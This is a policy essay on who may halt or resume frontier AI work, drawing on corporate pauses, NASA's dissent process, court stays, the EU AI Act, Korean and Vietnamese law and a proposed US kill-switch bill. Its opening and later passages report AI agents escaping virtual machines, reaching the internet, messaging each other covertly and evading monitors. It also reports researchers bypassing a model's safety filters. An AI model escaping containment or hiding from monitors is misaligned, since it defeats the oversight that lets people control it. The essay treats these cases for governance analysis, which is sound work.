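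Those agents escaped from virtual machines, the software compartments meant to keep each job apart, and reached the live internet. They also passed messages to one another through a computer's hardware. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's main evidence, that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

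"Trivially" is a modest standard. It means that, as far as the company's own agents could tell in eleven days, the remaining routes were difficult or visible. Even with the pause over, OpenAI is training its most advanced models without live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be. Narrowing a halt to a smaller restriction is often a sensible way to resume, but staff need to know what would end the restriction, or they will start to treat it as arbitrary.

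No outsider approved the restart or confirmed that it was safe. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pilot was separate from the September incident, so these findings don't show that the restart was unsafe.

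On 28 September, while the pause was still on, OpenAI argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full "safety case", of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as something the company is still working towards. OpenAI has since included attacks by its own agents in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

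On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in a post on its alignment and security work that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's management was free to lift this pause, unlike the June withdrawal of its Fable 5 model, which followed a government order.

No published account of these pauses describes an employee who defied one. That is mildly encouraging, but almost all of the accounts come from the companies themselves. An engineer who quietly kept a job running would appear in them only if somebody noticed and the company chose to disclose it.

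### Microsoft's test in India

An older, better-documented allegation that staff went ahead without safety approval concerns OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2022 the companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that he had heard from others that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out.

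Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in them and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account, so the evidence of what its leadership knew at the time comes mostly from former insiders.

The product team skipped an approval it needed before the test. This was not strictly an override, since nobody had ordered Microsoft to stop. But a requirement for approval works like a halt that stays in force until somebody lifts it, and a team that ignores one will probably ignore the other. The board's reported inaction may matter more than the missing approval. By the time the board learned of the test, real users had the product, and refusing approval would have meant withdrawing something Microsoft was already using. When a safety body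 does not respond to a skipped approval, it allows the override and nobody has to justify it.

### Why the launch team should not decide alone

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared the cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA, Thiokol's customer, objected. Thiokol's managers then met privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He changed his position, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The shuttle broke apart seventy-three seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

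The managers could overrule their engineers, and they did so in a meeting where everyone's job depended on pleasing the customer. A simple calculation shows why this dependence matters even when everyone is honest.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will cause 100 units of harm if it fails after release, and that delaying it to fix the problem will cause 5 units. The company should delay if the chance of failure is above 5/100, or 5 percent. Now suppose that most of the harm from a failure would fall on outsiders. The launch team would bear only a fifth of it, or 20 units, but all of the harm from a delay. The team will want to delay only if the chance of failure is above 5/20, or 25 percent. If the true chance is 15 percent, the team will sincerely but wrongly think that the halt is a mistake.

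More information about the risk wouldn't fix this. The team in the example knows the true chance of failure and still makes the wrong choice, because it weighs the consequences differently. So the argument for separation applies even if the launch team understands the model better than anyone else in the company. The team should supply the evidence, and someone who doesn't gain from the launch should decide what to do.

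NASA adopted this idea after losing a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in February 2003. The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver from them. NASA headquarters would directly fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA now divides authority in all its spaceflight programmes between programme managers and technical authorities. The programme manager is responsible for the budget, the schedule and the result. The technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, have their own funding and their own line of command up to the head of the agency. The manager can accept a remaining safety risk only if the technical authority agrees that it is acceptable. If the risk endangers people's lives, those people or their representatives must also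 consent.

At NASA, anyone on the team who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can lodge a formal dissent. The two sides set out the facts and their positions in writing and take them to the next level of management. If that does not settle the matter, they can take it up level by level to the Administrator, who heads the agency and makes the final decision.

In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after *Columbia*, NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety both recorded a "no-go" because insulating foam might still break off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue, so the main risk was to the vehicle. Partly for this reason, the two officials chose not to appeal or try to block the launch. *Discovery* launched on 4 July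 and returned safely.

Griffin overruled the halt in a much better way than Thiokol did, though one safe return doesn't show that he was right. He was responsible for both the schedule and the crew, had the objections in writing, and gave a reason that the objectors could examine. They could also tell the public that they had disagreed.

A company that copies NASA's system should change two things, starting with what happens while a dispute is still going up the chain. NASA lets a programme manager proceed "at risk" in the meantime, as long as the next level up knows. That may be tolerable for a design decision that engineers can undo later, but when a model may be attacking other companies' computers, the halt should hold until somebody has ruled on the objection. NASA is stricter at the launch pad, where, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket.

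The second is who hears the final appeal. NASA's Administrator is a public official with no financial stake in launching the shuttle on time. An AI company's chief executive may well own shares in it and is usually trying to beat a competitor, so the final decision on a serious halt should belong to people without that stake. OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's Trust are the natural candidates, but both would need to hear of a dispute while the halt is still in force, because they could do little about an overruling they learned of a month later.

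### When the safety team stops too much

The main argument against giving a separate team the power to halt a deployment is that the team will use it too often. Safety officers may lose their careers if they allow a disaster, but they rarely face consequences for blocking a harmless product.

Using the same invented figures, suppose that the safety team feels the full 100 units of harm from a failure but only a tenth of the harm from delay, or 0.5 units. It will want to stop the release if the chance of failure is above 0.5 percent, when the right threshold is 5 percent. If the true chance is 2 percent, the team will insist on a delay that does more harm than good, so separation will have made the company too quick to stop a release instead of too slow.

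Unnecessary stops can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it watches, and says meeting the new security standards has caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The first version of its session monitor was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. If staff learn that most halts are pointless, they will look for ways around the next one, even though it may be necessary.

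This is a good argument against an absolute veto. It is much weaker against a halt that can be overruled through a proper appeal, because the person who hears the appeal can weigh the downsides of delay. In the example, that person would let the release go ahead at a 2 percent risk but uphold the halt against the launch team at 15 percent. The appeal has to be quick, because the safety team has an absolute veto until it is decided.

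A company can also make its safety team share the burden of a halt without rewarding it for launches. It could require whoever orders a halt to state what evidence would end it, and require the safety team to help gather that evidence. At OpenAI, the safety team would then share the work of moving paused jobs into secure environments. Safety officers who have to help clear the backlog of paused jobs are less likely to overlook it.

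Judging safety staff by results would be a mistake, because they can avoid every failure by refusing everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. They want reviewers to judge instead whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time. They also warn against counting stops as a measure of success, and think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

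### Putting a name on the decision

Their main proposal is that the company keep a written record of every consequential decision and name the person responsible for it. The company writes down, before it acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be undone. It adds what happened afterwards. If the decision-maker overrode a warning, the record includes their name.

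An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary naming the person responsible for the decision. Only the supervisor would see the names of those who objected, so that a junior engineer could object without facing retaliation. Toyota offers similar protection on its assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish them for it.

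For OpenAI's September pause, such a record would add very little paperwork. It would include the name of the person who decided on 1 October that training could resume, any objections, and the known weaknesses that remained. OpenAI has already published much of the technical evidence, but it has not named a person who could later be asked why an eleven-day pause was long enough.

The company might name someone as a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the named person to be senior and by keeping the rest of the evidence and objections on the record. They also want a bad outcome to trigger a review of the institution, not only of that person. These measures might work at a company that wants them to, but one that doesn't could still write down the objections after making up its mind. The record would then look thorough even though nobody had a chance to change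 the decision.

A record is also of little use without consequences. Under the scheme, a sufficiently serious outcome, or credible signs that the process failed, would lead to a public review, and a decision-maker who had ignored a warning without a written reason would have no defence. Having to write that reason before cancelling a halt is probably the most useful part for an executive. Thiokol's managers would have had to explain in writing why the seals were safe in the cold, just after their own engineers had told them that the seals might not be.

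## Contesting a halt ordered by a regulator

An engineer who disagrees with a pause imposed by the company can appeal to the chief executive, who may lift it, but the chief executive cannot lift a halt ordered by a regulator. The company can ask the regulator to reconsider. It can also ask a court to cancel the order or to suspend it while the case goes on (a stay). Until the regulator or a court acts, the company must generally obey the order, even if it is sure that the order is unlawful and even if a court later agrees.

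### Orders that may be unlawful

In April 1963 the city of Birmingham, Alabama, obtained a court injunction barring civil rights marches without a permit. The judge had heard only the city's side. Martin Luther King Jr., Wyatt Tee Walker and six other ministers believed the injunction was unconstitutional. They did not ask a court to lift it, and the marches went ahead on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. The state court found the ministers in contempt and sentenced each to five days in jail and a $50 fine.

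In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the injunction raised serious constitutional doubts. But it held that the ministers should have challenged it in court before they marched, because nobody can be the judge in their own case, however good their motives.

Two years later the Supreme Court overturned a separate conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the eight ministers, for the same Good Friday march. He had been convicted of breaking the city's parade ordinance, which was unconstitutional. So a person who breaks a law can win by showing that the law was unconstitutional, but that defense usually fails for someone who breaks a court order.

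The majority in *Walker* left room for exceptions. A person may be able to disobey a court order first and challenge it later if the court had no jurisdiction, if the order is "transparently invalid", or if an attempt to challenge it met with delay or frustration. These exceptions would rarely apply to an AI company. Weak evidence for a halt is a good ground for appeal, but it doesn't make the order transparently invalid.

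US regulators differ in whether they can order a halt without a court. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the people there and recommend that the government go to court. The FAA, by contrast, grounded the 737 MAX immediately without going to court. The Clean Air Act falls in between, according to Perez. The Environmental Protection Agency can sue, and if a lawsuit isn't practicable, it can issue its own order for up to sixty days.

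Ignoring an agency's order usually leads to fines, the loss of a licence or a lawsuit from the agency, but it is not contempt of court. When the agency penalizes or sues the company, the company can sometimes argue that the order was unlawful. Congress may rule out this defence by requiring every challenge to go to a particular court by a deadline. The Supreme Court upheld such a limit in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), so meat dealers charged with breaking wartime price controls could not argue in their defence that the controls were invalid. If the agency wins an injunction, the rule in *Walker* applies from then on.

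Obeying only the letter of a court order is also risky. In a case brought by Epic Games, a US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen that the court found Apple had designed to put customers off. The court held Apple in civil contempt, and an appeals court agreed on that point. In June 2026 the Supreme Court took up the question of whether a company can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" if the text doesn't mention what the company did. A developer that answered a court's halt by releasing a lightly retrained model under a new name would run a similar risk.

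### How to get a stay

A company normally asks the agency to suspend its own order before asking a court to do so. US courts consider whether the company is likely to win its case, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm that suspending the order would cause others, and where the public interest lies. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over the navy's use of sonar, the Supreme Court held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough for a preliminary injunction.

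This test is difficult for an AI developer to meet. Lost sales often don't count as irreparable harm, though a developer can argue that they should if it can't recover them from the government. If the regulator also claims that the model could help someone attack a power grid, the developer's losses will look small by comparison, and a judge who has never seen the model will hesitate to call the claim wrong.

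Companies sometimes win challenges to a regulator's halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a district court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced the ban with a nearly identical one. The district judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the first ban. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A developer that wins a stay against a vague order can expect the regulator to issue a better-drafted one.

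European law starts from a similar position. A lawsuit against a European Commission decision does not suspend it, although the EU courts can do so if the circumstances require it. National rules vary. In Germany, an objection or lawsuit against an administrative order normally does suspend it, unless a statute or the authority makes the order take effect immediately. The same halt could therefore bind a company during its appeal in one country but not in another.

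EU law also lets companies contest an order before it is issued. Under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, which governs how national authorities police products, an authority must first give the company at least ten working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent, the authority can act immediately, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. The authority must also state the exact grounds for its order and tell the company what remedies it has.

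A good compromise is to let the regulator stop a dangerous AI system immediately and give the company deploying it a hearing while the facts are fresh. The company can then explain what the regulator may not know, such as how many nurses are on a hospital ward. A hearing places little burden on the regulator, whereas a court case may outlast the halt.

### The EU AI Act's powers to stop a system

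The AI Act sets out several powers and duties to stop an AI system, which differ between a hospital and the system's developer. Article 14(4)(e) requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The hospital's staff may then use the button. Perez points out that no public authority has any power over it.

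Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend a risky system. It binds the hospital directly and matters more to the ward than the developer's contract does. EU product law defines a risk as a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. Once the developer has warned of a fault that may be suppressing alerts, the hospital probably has reason to think the monitor presents such a risk. It must then suspend the monitor and tell the authorities. Persuading the developer to withdraw its notice would not end that duty if the fault remained.

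The Act's urgency exceptions, such as the one for police, don't cover a ward that cannot safely stop using a monitor immediately. If the hospital took three hours to bring in more nurses before suspending the monitor, it would have to argue that it still acted "without undue delay". That seems a fair reading, but the Act doesn't state it. An authority can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to public bodies, which would include many hospitals.

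Articles 79 to 83 give powers to national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products already on sale. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the Act must require the "relevant operator" to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. If the operator doesn't, the authority must itself restrict or remove the system. Ordinarily, the operator would have at least ten working days to be heard and then up to fifteen to comply, about five weeks in all.

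The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers, so an authority could address an order to the hospital. Orders would more often go to the developer, since a hospital can't withdraw a product from the market. But the ward might lose its monitor either way, because the Act defines a recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have.

Article 80 covers developers that have wrongly classed a system as not high-risk. Article 81 lets the Commission review a national measure against a system that breaks the rules. If the Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system. A company that doesn't contest a halt in one small country may therefore face the same halt in every member state.

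Article 82 of the EU AI Act covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The regulator must require the relevant operator to remove the risk, so compliance is no defence. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as missing documents, which the developer must correct. If it doesn't, the regulator can have the system taken off the market.

The Commission oversees general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and often sit underneath other companies' products. Article 93 lets it "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, but Article 101 lets it fine a developer that doesn't comply. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. None of this binds the deployer, which will just lose access to the model.

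The EU's 2026 amendments delayed the duties on high-risk systems but left the enforcement powers on their original date:

| Articles | What they do | Who must act | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Require a built-in stop | Developer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(5) | Require suspension of a risky system | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 79 and 82 | Let national authorities order corrective measures | Developer, deployer or another operator | 2 August 2026 |
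| 80 and 83 | Correct wrong classifications and formal faults | Developer | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 and 101 | Let the Commission restrict a general-purpose model and fine its developer | Developer | 2 August 2026 |

The later of the two dates applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, probably including the ward's monitor. National authorities now have their powers, but because of the delay, a developer or hospital can breach little in that part of the Act until the high-risk duties start to apply.

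### Korea's "good cause" and Vietnam's suspensions

Korea's rule is unusual in letting those who are asked to shut down a system refuse if they have good cause. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The request can go to those who use a system as well as those who develop or provide it, and they must comply "in the absence of good cause".

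A Korean hospital could argue that it has good cause to refuse because a sudden shutdown would endanger more patients than the fault would. It wouldn't need a stay first, since the duty to comply does not arise if the cause is good. The Korean rule therefore takes the danger of stopping into account, which the EU's Article 26(5) does not. But the Korean provision doesn't define good cause, so the hospital decides for itself and finds out later whether the government or a court agrees. Because the agency can make the request only when lives or bodies are in danger, a similar danger from stopping should count as good cause, but lost revenue presumably shouldn't.

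Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency. Dozens of officials might be able to use it, but no agency has the job of preparing for it, and a newer Korean law funds research into how to build the shutdown function. That law, the Framework Act on AI, took effect in January 2026 and adds a slower power. After investigating a breach of the law's safety duties, the Minister of Science and ICT can order a business to stop or correct the breach, and the business faces a fine if it refuses. The law covers businesses that sell services built on someone else's AI as well as those that develop their own.

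Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system when a serious incident occurs. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help with the repair. The authorities can require a temporary suspension "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act.

AI systems that were already running when Vietnam's law took effect get extra time to comply, eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance and twelve months elsewhere. During that time the authority can suspend or end their use if it determines that they risk causing serious harm, without waiting for an incident. Until September 2027, it could therefore halt an old monitor on a hospital ward because of a suspected fault. If the monitor was installed after the law took effect, the general rule on incidents would let the authority step in only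 after a serious incident. It is odd that the newer system is harder to stop, and a legislature copying this law would do better to apply the risk test to both.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez found a binding stop requirement in seven of forty instruments: the EU AI Act, the two Korean acts, Vietnam's law, California's AI Transparency Act and two sets of Chinese measures. He counted an instrument if it lets an authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires developers to build in the ability to stop.

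Even among the seven, most provisions stop a service or a use but leave the AI system running. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the circumstances are serious. Only the EU Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running system.

The share that these seven represent depends partly on how one counts the entries. Perez includes thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem and never require a stop. Counting them as one entry would make the share seven out of 28, or a quarter instead of about a sixth. A dozen of the other entries are international principles, technical standards and company commitments, which were never likely to contain enforceable orders. It would be fairer to say that only a few governments have written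 powers to stop AI systems.

He also left out laws that were not written for AI, including the one the US government used for the most prominent halt of 2026.

### The directive against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but it had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past the filters. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of how much this mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method had exposed a handful of minor flaws that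 other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from both models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) both announced the withdrawal and objected to the order. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

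Anthropic had good reasons to obey first. The letter was of a kind that tells one company it now needs a licence for a particular export, and it took effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. Wilfully breaking US export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to twenty years in prison. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so Anthropic would have needed a less common ground for suing. It was also already fighting the government in two courts over a Pentagon blacklisting.

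Anthropic had serious legal objections to the Commerce Department's export-control letter, the text of which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreign nationals from every country.

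That essay also questions whether using a model is an export at all. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had earlier said that merely having potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it. The government's best reply is that a foreign company could send a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay counters that export rules already exclude ready-to-run software from a similar restriction, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he too doubted that remote use was an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

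The first to sue was a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, after its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic was not a party and that Legion also planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", wording that appears chosen to meet the test for such an injunction. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive worried about the precedent and asked what would prevent the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

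Legion's case shows how little a deployer can do when a regulator halts the developer. Legion had received no order it could defy, and it couldn't keep using a model that ran on Anthropic's servers. Even a successful challenge would have helped only if Anthropic then chose to restore access.

The government lifted the controls a week later, before a court could have done much, and the halt lasted nineteen days in all. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) notes that Anthropic got permission to bring back Mythos 5 a few days before the rest. On 30 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available again worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

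Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and Perez writes that the government checked it before access returned. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company also agreed to security commitments. Anthropic fixed the flaw even though it had argued in public that the flaw was too minor to justify a recall. This was sensible, since a company can think an order is wrong and still do the work that would persuade the regulator to lift it, and here that work probably took less time than a lawsuit would have.

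It is harder to say whether the public objection helped, because the government had its own reason to settle quickly. A long ban on a leading American model would have damaged confidence in the whole industry. But the objection doesn't seem to have harmed Anthropic, and it put the company's evidence on the record in case the talks failed.

The government handled the process poorly, even if its worry about Fable was justified. In its letter to Anthropic, it didn't specify the danger or explain what would end the halt. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the directive and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The FAA did better when it grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents. It set no end date, but its order let airlines fly again once they had modified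 the battery by an approved method, so they knew what to work on.

In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest because the government asked it to. The request rested on voluntary agreements, so OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it may not have felt free to do so after watching Anthropic lose two models in an evening.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to give the US government a shutdown power specific to AI. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu complains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model from producing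 output, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The Secretary could give such an order only to a large supplier that operates the model, or a product containing it, and offers it to others. The supplier and its affiliates must together earn at least $500 million a year from it, and the model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A hospital would not qualify, but a big software company that sold a service built on someone else's model might. The supplier would have to tell its users about the order as far as practicable, save the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied, and the department would then check.

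A company that disagreed could petition the Secretary for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the petition would not suspend the order. As with a court order under *Walker*, the company would have to comply while contesting it. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within sixty days of the order. The bill doesn't provide for a stay there, though appeals courts can generally grant one under their ordinary rules.

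A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and the chance of a hearing. If it petitioned at the last moment and kept its model running until it got an answer seven days after the order, it would risk a penalty of up to $140 million. The fine would deter a smaller supplier much more than a giant one. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum daily fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, the fine would be about 15 percent of daily revenue, and some executives might decide to pay it to stay online through an appeal. The EU caps its fine at 3 percent of annual turnover, so the maximum rises with the size of the company and would be $1.5 billion for the larger one.

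The bill's biggest problem is that the power applies only after an incident has occurred, although Lieu's office describes it as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Qualifying incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, a loss of control, and unintended conduct by the model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing does not count.

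Read literally, this would probably not have covered Fable. Amazon's researchers had found a way past the filters, but nobody had shown that it led to any of the listed incidents. It might not even have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* cites as background to the bill. That attack began in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion for testing applied. The government would have replied that testing is supposed to happen in a controlled environment and that the agents had left theirs. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence saying that an incident counts once it affects anyone outside the test.

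The bill also does not set an end date for an order or say what a company must do to have one lifted. Perez proposes that emergency orders should expire after a short period unless the regulator shows again that they are necessary, and that each should state the conditions for restarting. That would be an improvement, because the regulator would have to keep justifying the halt and the company could focus on meeting the conditions.

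The bill has not become law. On 4 October 2026, Perez listed it as H.R. 9917, with one cosponsor, and reported that its last step was a referral to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. A proposed amendment would let operators challenge a shutdown in the High Court. English courts already review government decisions, but seeking review doesn't normally suspend the decision. Unless the amendment changed that, an operator would have to keep its system off until it won the case or persuaded a judge to grant temporary relief.

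## Waivers in civil agencies and armed forces

A deployer that accepts a halt as lawful but finds it unworkable needs a waiver more than a court ruling. US civil agencies have a detailed waiver procedure for AI, whose current version dates from April 2025. The Pentagon has an older procedure for autonomous weapons and, since January 2026, a board that can waive many of the department's internal rules. If soldiers receive an order to stop or carry on when nobody has granted a waiver, the general law of military orders applies.

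### The civil waiver, step by step

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, set out the procedure for civil agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum's safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The hospital ward's monitor would very probably count if the ward belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

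An agency must test such a system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and maintain suitable human oversight. It must also let affected people appeal and let users and the public comment. Someone who took no part in developing the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements. If a system still does not meet them, the agency must "safely discontinue" using it.

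This duty works like a halt that takes effect without an inspector or a judge. The word "safely" presumably gives a hospital time to bring in more nurses before the halt, although the memorandum sets no time limit.

An agency that wants to keep the system running without one of the safeguards needs a waiver:

1. The agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, assesses the risk of that particular system in the setting where the agency uses it.
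2. The officer finds in writing that meeting the safeguard would, on balance, put people's safety or rights at greater risk, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to work the agency considers critical.
3. The officer grants the waiver personally and may not delegate the decision to a subordinate.
4. Within 30 days the officer reports the waiver's scope, justification and evidence to OMB.
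5. The agency publishes a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. An agency with no active waivers must publish that fact.
6. The officer certifies every year that the waiver is still valid, reassesses it sooner if conditions change significantly, and may revoke it at any time.

The first ground covers safeguards that would increase the risk they are meant to reduce. For example, testing a flood-warning system might mean taking it offline for a month in the wet season. The second ground requires only an obstacle to work that the agency considers critical, even if nobody is in danger. It is much looser than the emergency rule for nuclear plants, which lets operators depart from their licence only to protect the public.

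The chief AI officer who judges these grounds is also responsible under M-25-21 for promoting AI within the agency, and so is not neutral. OMB may learn of a waiver only after it has taken effect, and the memorandum gives OMB no explicit power to refuse one, so publication is the main outside check.

These waivers would not help the senior nurse at two in the morning. The only person who can sign one is probably asleep, and even a signed waiver would lift only OMB's safeguard. The hospital's contract would still require it to comply with the developer's suspension.

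Small pilot programmes don't need a waiver if the chief AI officer has certified them. The safeguards also don't cover intelligence agencies or AI that is part of national security systems, which include most weapons. They do cover the Pentagon's ordinary office AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Pentagon from listing its AI uses but not from publishing its waivers. An agency that keeps a use secret must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many safeguards it has waived for each.

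### What agencies did at the deadline

The first summaries of waivers were due on 3 April 2026, the same day as the safeguards. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and identified one waiver. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver.

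That leaves no identified waiver for a high-impact system among the roughly 3,600 AI uses that federal agencies reported for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Most of those uses didn't need a waiver because they weren't high-impact or weren't yet in operation. FedScoop may also have missed some waivers, since several large departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had not updated their inventories.

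A low number of waivers would be encouraging if it meant that agencies had met the safeguards, and some probably did. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The State Department retired one pilot use, but its other two high-impact uses had met only some of the safeguards, and its inventory described no appeal process for either.

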